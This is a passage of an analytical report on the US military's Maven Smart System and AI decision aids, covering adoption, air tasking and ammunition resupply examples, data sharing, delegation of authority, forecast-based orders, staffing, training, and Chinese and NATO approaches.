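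On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven's conversion into a programme of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo, which puts AI at the centre of the plan to connect US sensors, weapons and commanders. Emelia Probasco told the outlet that the services had not organised formal training because Maven lacked this status. She also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, so the change could slow the improvements that made it popular. A former senior defence official asked whether Maven would remain a way to share information or become the system through which commanders direct attacks.

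Feinberg listed almost two dozen tasks for officials to finish by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the officials met the deadline.

Maven is becoming routine in the Marine Corps. Since 7 July, all units have had to report their operations through a Maven application, which replaced manual situation reports (Military Times, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, 2026). An agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any suitable network (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The previous licence covered only certain commands, on one secret network. The Marine Corps has encouraged commands to appoint someone to lead the change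 and said that an implementation plan will follow.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users. Stanley saw the question as no longer whether Maven works but how to extend it to over three million. Wide use shows that people find Maven useful or that their superiors require it, but not that they make better decisions with it. Stanley also credits Maven with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds" and the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, but Stanley does not explain how anyone measured either.

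### Ammunition supply

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two military processes that decision aids could speed up, though neither proposed aid exists yet. One process is the supply of ammunition to artillery. If Maven finds targets faster, the guns run out of shells sooner, and the delay moves from targeting to resupply.

In this invented example, trucks bring an artillery battalion 600 shells at a time.

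| | Shells an hour while firing | Hours between deliveries | Average shells an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow targeting | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| Fast targeting | 150 | 8 | 75 |
| Fast targeting and faster resupply | 150 | 6 | 100 |

Targeting three times as fast increases the average rate of fire by only half, because the guns are then empty for four hours out of every eight. Even faster targeting would not increase the rate further, but cutting two hours from each ammunition delivery would increase it by a third.

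Officers now plan ammunition resupply for the guns by forecasting what they will need, collecting reports of what each unit has and expects to use over the next three days, ordering the ammunition and arranging its delivery. Maven already has the planned targets, from which software can estimate demand. If it also had current data on stocks, trucks, drivers and roads, it could keep a draft order ready for an officer to approve. The planning might then take minutes, though loading and driving would take as long as before. Parcel companies already solve the routing problem every day, but the Army would have to adapt their methods for deliveries that may come under fire.

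Planning ammunition resupply is one of the better uses for a forecast. Loading trucks because an artillery battery will probably run short is only preparation, and if the prediction is wrong, the trucks can usually go to another battery. The forecast also depends largely on the army's own firing plans, which it knows much better than the enemy's.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The other case is the joint air tasking cycle, the process by which US forces plan air strikes. It is more complex because each mission needs suitable weapons, aircraft and qualified crews, and often tankers and escorts. Planning for each day of flying begins 72 hours before that day starts, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War.

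| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Work | What an aid could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into directions for air forces | Not part of the proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Develop, propose and rank targets | Keep one current list and prepare briefings from it |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then assign and schedule aircraft | Gather the facts for choosing weapons and calculate the schedule |
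| Producing orders | 18 to 12 | Set out routes, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling | Write the orders and versions that allies may see |
| Execution | 0, then for 24 hours | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Existing tools already help |
| Assessment | During and after flying | Judge the results | Maven already helps |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that an aid would accelerate steps that take up 60 of the 72 hours. Because the stages overlap, those steps span only 48 hours, counting down from hour 60 to hour 12. Even if they took no time, the cycle would still last 24 hours, with 12 for guidance and 12 for squadrons to prepare once they have their orders.

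A smaller saving is more realistic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think assigning and scheduling aircraft might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. If that took four hours, and producing the orders took two hours instead of six, the cycle would shrink to 54 to 60 hours, provided none of the saved time overlapped with other work.

Software might help more by making late changes easier. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts. To add a target after that, planners have to take aircraft from another mission, which can disrupt the refuelling and escort plans for several others. One of the two researchers saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when a couple of dozen existing targets became urgent. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but few aircraft are on call for it. A program that could rework the whole schedule in minutes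 would be useful even if the cycle still took 72 hours.

A shorter cycle would also let commanders rely less on prediction. If the target list closes 36 hours before a 24-hour flying day, planners have to judge which targets will matter 36 to 60 hours later. If it closed 12 hours before, they would only have to look 12 to 36 hours ahead. AI would then help commanders wait for better information rather than act earlier on a forecast.

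Target development is the riskiest stage to shorten. Much of the work is reconciling spreadsheets and slides, which software could do, but this is also when staff should check what each target is. A single target list would prevent mix-ups between old and new copies, but it would not have saved the school at Minab.

The proposal to automate the schedule has fairly good support because tools in the DASH trials did similar work well, though they worked from tidied data. The estimate that scheduling now takes 12 to 18 hours is weaker because it comes from a 2005 dissertation. A trial should first measure how long today's staffs take.

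### Data in unit spreadsheets

Suppose a target needs four long-range missiles that only some pilots are qualified to fire. The planning software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but only the squadron's own files show whether those pilots are qualified. Somebody has to telephone the squadron to check, which delays a schedule that took seconds to calculate.

Out-of-date data can be worse than missing data, which is at least easy to flag. If 5% of the pilot records in a plan with 200 flights are out of date, about ten flights may have the wrong pilot. Nobody knows which ten, so a careful planner has to check all 200.

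Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard access to data as the main obstacle. Companies such as FedEx can use scheduling software because they have current information on their vehicles, warehouses and workers. Military units often treat the same kind of information as local paperwork. They also worry that outsiders will misunderstand it or find mistakes in it. That worry is reasonable, but planners could learn the data's limits from the people who keep it.

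The Pentagon promised common data standards twenty years ago and has since made good progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of its units. It has made much less progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and spare parts. Hegseth's memorandum is more forceful than earlier efforts. It gave each part of the department 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data, and it gives anyone who refuses a request from the AI office seven days to justify the refusal.

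That should help when a unit will not share its spreadsheet, but not when the spreadsheet is out of date. The Marine Corps' new reporting rule may do more to keep data current, because units enter their reports directly into Maven and nobody has to copy them later. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* also opens data on manpower, readiness and logistics to the service's AI projects. The accuracy of the data will depend on whether the people who enter it get anything useful back.

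### Who decides when everyone sees the same map

Stanley describes Maven as a single view shared by everyone from an operator at the front to the President. A general who can see what a captain sees can much more easily make the captain's decisions. Headquarters may also know things the captain does not, such as where another service's aircraft are. But asking headquarters takes time, and the link may fail.

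Suppose a local commander decides correctly 80% of the time and headquarters does so 90% of the time, but an answer from headquarters arrives in time in only 85% of cases.

| Rule | Right decision in time |
| --- | --- |
| The local commander always decides | 80% |
| Only headquarters may decide | 76.5% |
| Headquarters decides, but the local commander acts if no answer comes | 88.5% |

In this example, giving headquarters sole authority produces the worst results, even though its judgement is better. The mixed rule does best, and it is close to what mission command already requires of subordinates who lose contact. The 88.5% figure is calculated as if waiting did no harm, but it does when the decision window is short. An order should therefore state how long to wait before acting alone.

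Communication links fail in war. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Pentagon plans to put small, portable data centres near the front so that the software can keep running while disconnected. But a unit that has lost contact would still get no news from anyone else, so its map would slowly go out of date.

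Some decisions belong at headquarters. If a brigade uses the last tanker aircraft, every other unit loses it, and the brigade cannot easily judge how that affects them. A planned strike on a fixed building can wait for a senior officer and a lawyer to review it. The case for delegation is strongest when there is little time to decide, the unit is using its own weapons, and local knowledge matters.

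Matei and Reed want units to send detailed data up and receive only short, relevant guidance in return, which would also suit units with weak communications. They propose adding instructions on this exchange to the Army's *Mission Command* manual. Their approach reduces overload, but captains would need a way to ask for what the software left out.

### Writing a forecast into an order

Current doctrine already has staffs prepare branches, but anticipatory command would also require orders based on forecasts. Each order would need to state the forecast's assumptions, when to act on it and who may commit force. For the reserve brigade in the earlier example, which prepares at a threshold of 20% and commits at 80%, the order might contain the following.

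| Part of the order | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Branch | If the enemy attacks in the north, the reserve blocks the northern road |
| Assumptions | The road bridge is intact, and no report behind the forecast is more than six hours old |
| Trigger to prepare | The forecast reaches 20%: fuel and load the brigade |
| Trigger to commit | The forecast reaches 80%, and two separate sources have seen enemy bridging equipment move north |
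| Who may commit | The division commander, or the brigade commander after 20 minutes without contact |
| Expiry | 06:00 tomorrow |

The assumptions matter because the forecast probability can stay high after the plan has become impossible. If someone blows up the bridge, the brigade should not set off, even if the forecast is still 95%. The expiry time stops a tired staff from acting on an out-of-date branch plan. Requiring two sources makes deception harder. If an enemy has a 30% chance of faking each sighting and the attempts are independent, it has a 9% chance of faking both.

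When the trigger to commit is reached, the decision should go to the named person, because an enemy could exploit an automatic response. That person also has to be reachable within the decision window, which for air defence means someone already on duty at the screen.

Matei and Reed describe a process, designed by the retired French general Gilles Desclaux and two colleagues, that could supply such triggers. The commander writes down the three to five questions that matter most to the decision. Simple rules raise an alert for events such as damage to a bridge, while people working with software judge harder matters, such as a change in the enemy's posture. The staff then check how accurate the alerts were and adjust the thresholds.

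These changes to existing practice are modest and seem sensible, but no public trial has compared staffs that write orders this way with staffs that do not. Such a trial would be inexpensive. Both groups could receive the same forecasts, some of them false, and umpires could count how often each committed its reserve wrongly or too late.

### Smaller staffs and better training

Advocates of smaller headquarters argue that software can do much of the clerical work and that large staffs are easy targets, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Matei and Reed would keep the senior officers who advise on life-and-death decisions but give them fewer support staff. They cite Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer's Adaptive Staff design, in which AI agents and people continually revise plans that link intelligence, logistics and firepower. Scale AI, a vendor, also argues for agents in its paper *Agentic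 Warfare* but concedes that comparative evidence is lacking.

That concession is a good reason not to reorganise headquarters around agents yet, and the Army War College's trouble with Donovan is another. Newer models are far more capable, but no published study has compared a small staff using agents with a full staff over a long operation.

A smaller staff can also do less when its decision aid fails. Suppose 40 people with an aid do the work of 100, and the aid fails one day in twenty. Average output is still 97% of the full staff's, but on the day the aid fails the headquarters can do only 40% of its work, and an enemy will try to make the failure coincide with its attack. Staff cuts are hard to reverse too, because experienced planners take years to train.

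Moving people to other jobs would be safer than removing them. If software freed a tenth of the 580 posts in a large division headquarters, 58 people would be available, four times the number in its two planning cells. Some could plan and others could check targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless decision roles and the responsibility for checking also change. They also warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need.

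Training has started, but much of it is brief. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026 and work on a standard eight-hour course for operators. The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users by May, but Stanley reported that just over 30,000 of them, or about 2.5%, had received training.

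Eight hours of training is enough to learn an aid's controls, but operators also need to practise with old data, with planted errors and with the aid switched off. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a strong reason to teach operators about known faults. Matei and Reed suggest tracking how often people adopt an aid's recommendations as a sign of trust, but used alone, this measure would give the best score to someone who accepts every recommendation.

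### Chinese and NATO approaches

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) faces the same choice over authority in a more centralised system. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes the PLA's plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI would help commanders make rapid decisions based on predictions. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that decision aids were among the systems the PLA wanted. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA hopes to buy, but they do not show how well any of it works.

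Official Chinese writing is more cautious than those plans might suggest. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, repeatedly assures readers that final authority and responsibility belong to the human commander. According to FPRI, the newspaper has also warned that automated decision-making may work poorly in fast-changing combat.

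It is harder to settle which human commander should decide. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) reports that some PLA researchers favour mission command, but that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. PLA commanders also share responsibility with political officers, according to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army analysis. If both must agree before a unit acts, faster planning software will not shorten their discussion.

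A leadership that dislikes delegating might favour shared data because it allows closer supervision of distant units. If those units then lost contact, they would have little practice at deciding alone. However, they might lose contact less often than Western planners hope, since Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, expects the PLA to have highly resilient command systems in a future crisis.

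In October 2026, *PLA Daily* assessed Maven in an article on the Chinese military's website, 中国军网 (*美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, roughly "The US military uses Maven to drive its shift to AI"). The article treats Maven as a permanent part of American command. It also says that jamming and camouflage make Maven less accurate, that storing so many secrets together is dangerous, and that the volume of output may overwhelm commanders. A rival's newspaper has good reason to stress such faults, but Pentagon figures from 2024 also showed Maven doing much worse in poor conditions.

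NATO has adopted Maven quickly. Wavell Room's *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal*, written by three members of the task force that introduced the system, reports that NATO completed the purchase in March 2025, after less than six months. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met all of the operational command's requirements on 22 June 2026 and is approved for use on classified networks. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* adds that NATO keeps the data on its own servers. The system supports models from Mistral and Meta, so a dispute with one supplier should do less damage than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

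Meeting technical requirements does not show that NATO's commanders decide better. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO used Maven to automate parts of the script and the opposing force's responses. NTSA, a trade association for military training, quotes a description of AI's role in organising the exercise as "still at a baby stage". The task force members want shared computer code, AI agents in core planning, and money for commanders to try prototypes. These advocates' proposals barely address which nation's officer may commit force on the basis of a forecast, a question that is likely to be harder for 32 allies than for one country.

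### How well the evidence supports each change

The ratings below concern the evidence that a change would improve command, however widely armed forces have already adopted it.

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current, shared data on a force's own units | Ordered, with compliance unclear | Strong: missing or outdated data caused trouble in trials and in war |
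| Software to schedule aircraft and write air orders | Proposed | Fairly strong: similar tools worked in trials, on tidied data |
| Training in how aids fail | Operator courses have begun | Fairly strong for the need, weak on which training works |
| Software to plan ammunition supply | Proposed | Moderate: the delay is real, but nobody has tested the aid |
| Local authority when contact fails | Existing US doctrine | Moderate: long experience, but no comparison using AI aids |
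| Stated assumptions, triggers and named authority for forecasts | Proposed additions to existing planning | Weak: good reasons, but no trial |
| New models within 30 days | Ordered | Weak: newer models are better, but testing may not keep up |
| Much smaller staffs | Proposed | Weak: savings in targeting, but no test of a whole headquarters |
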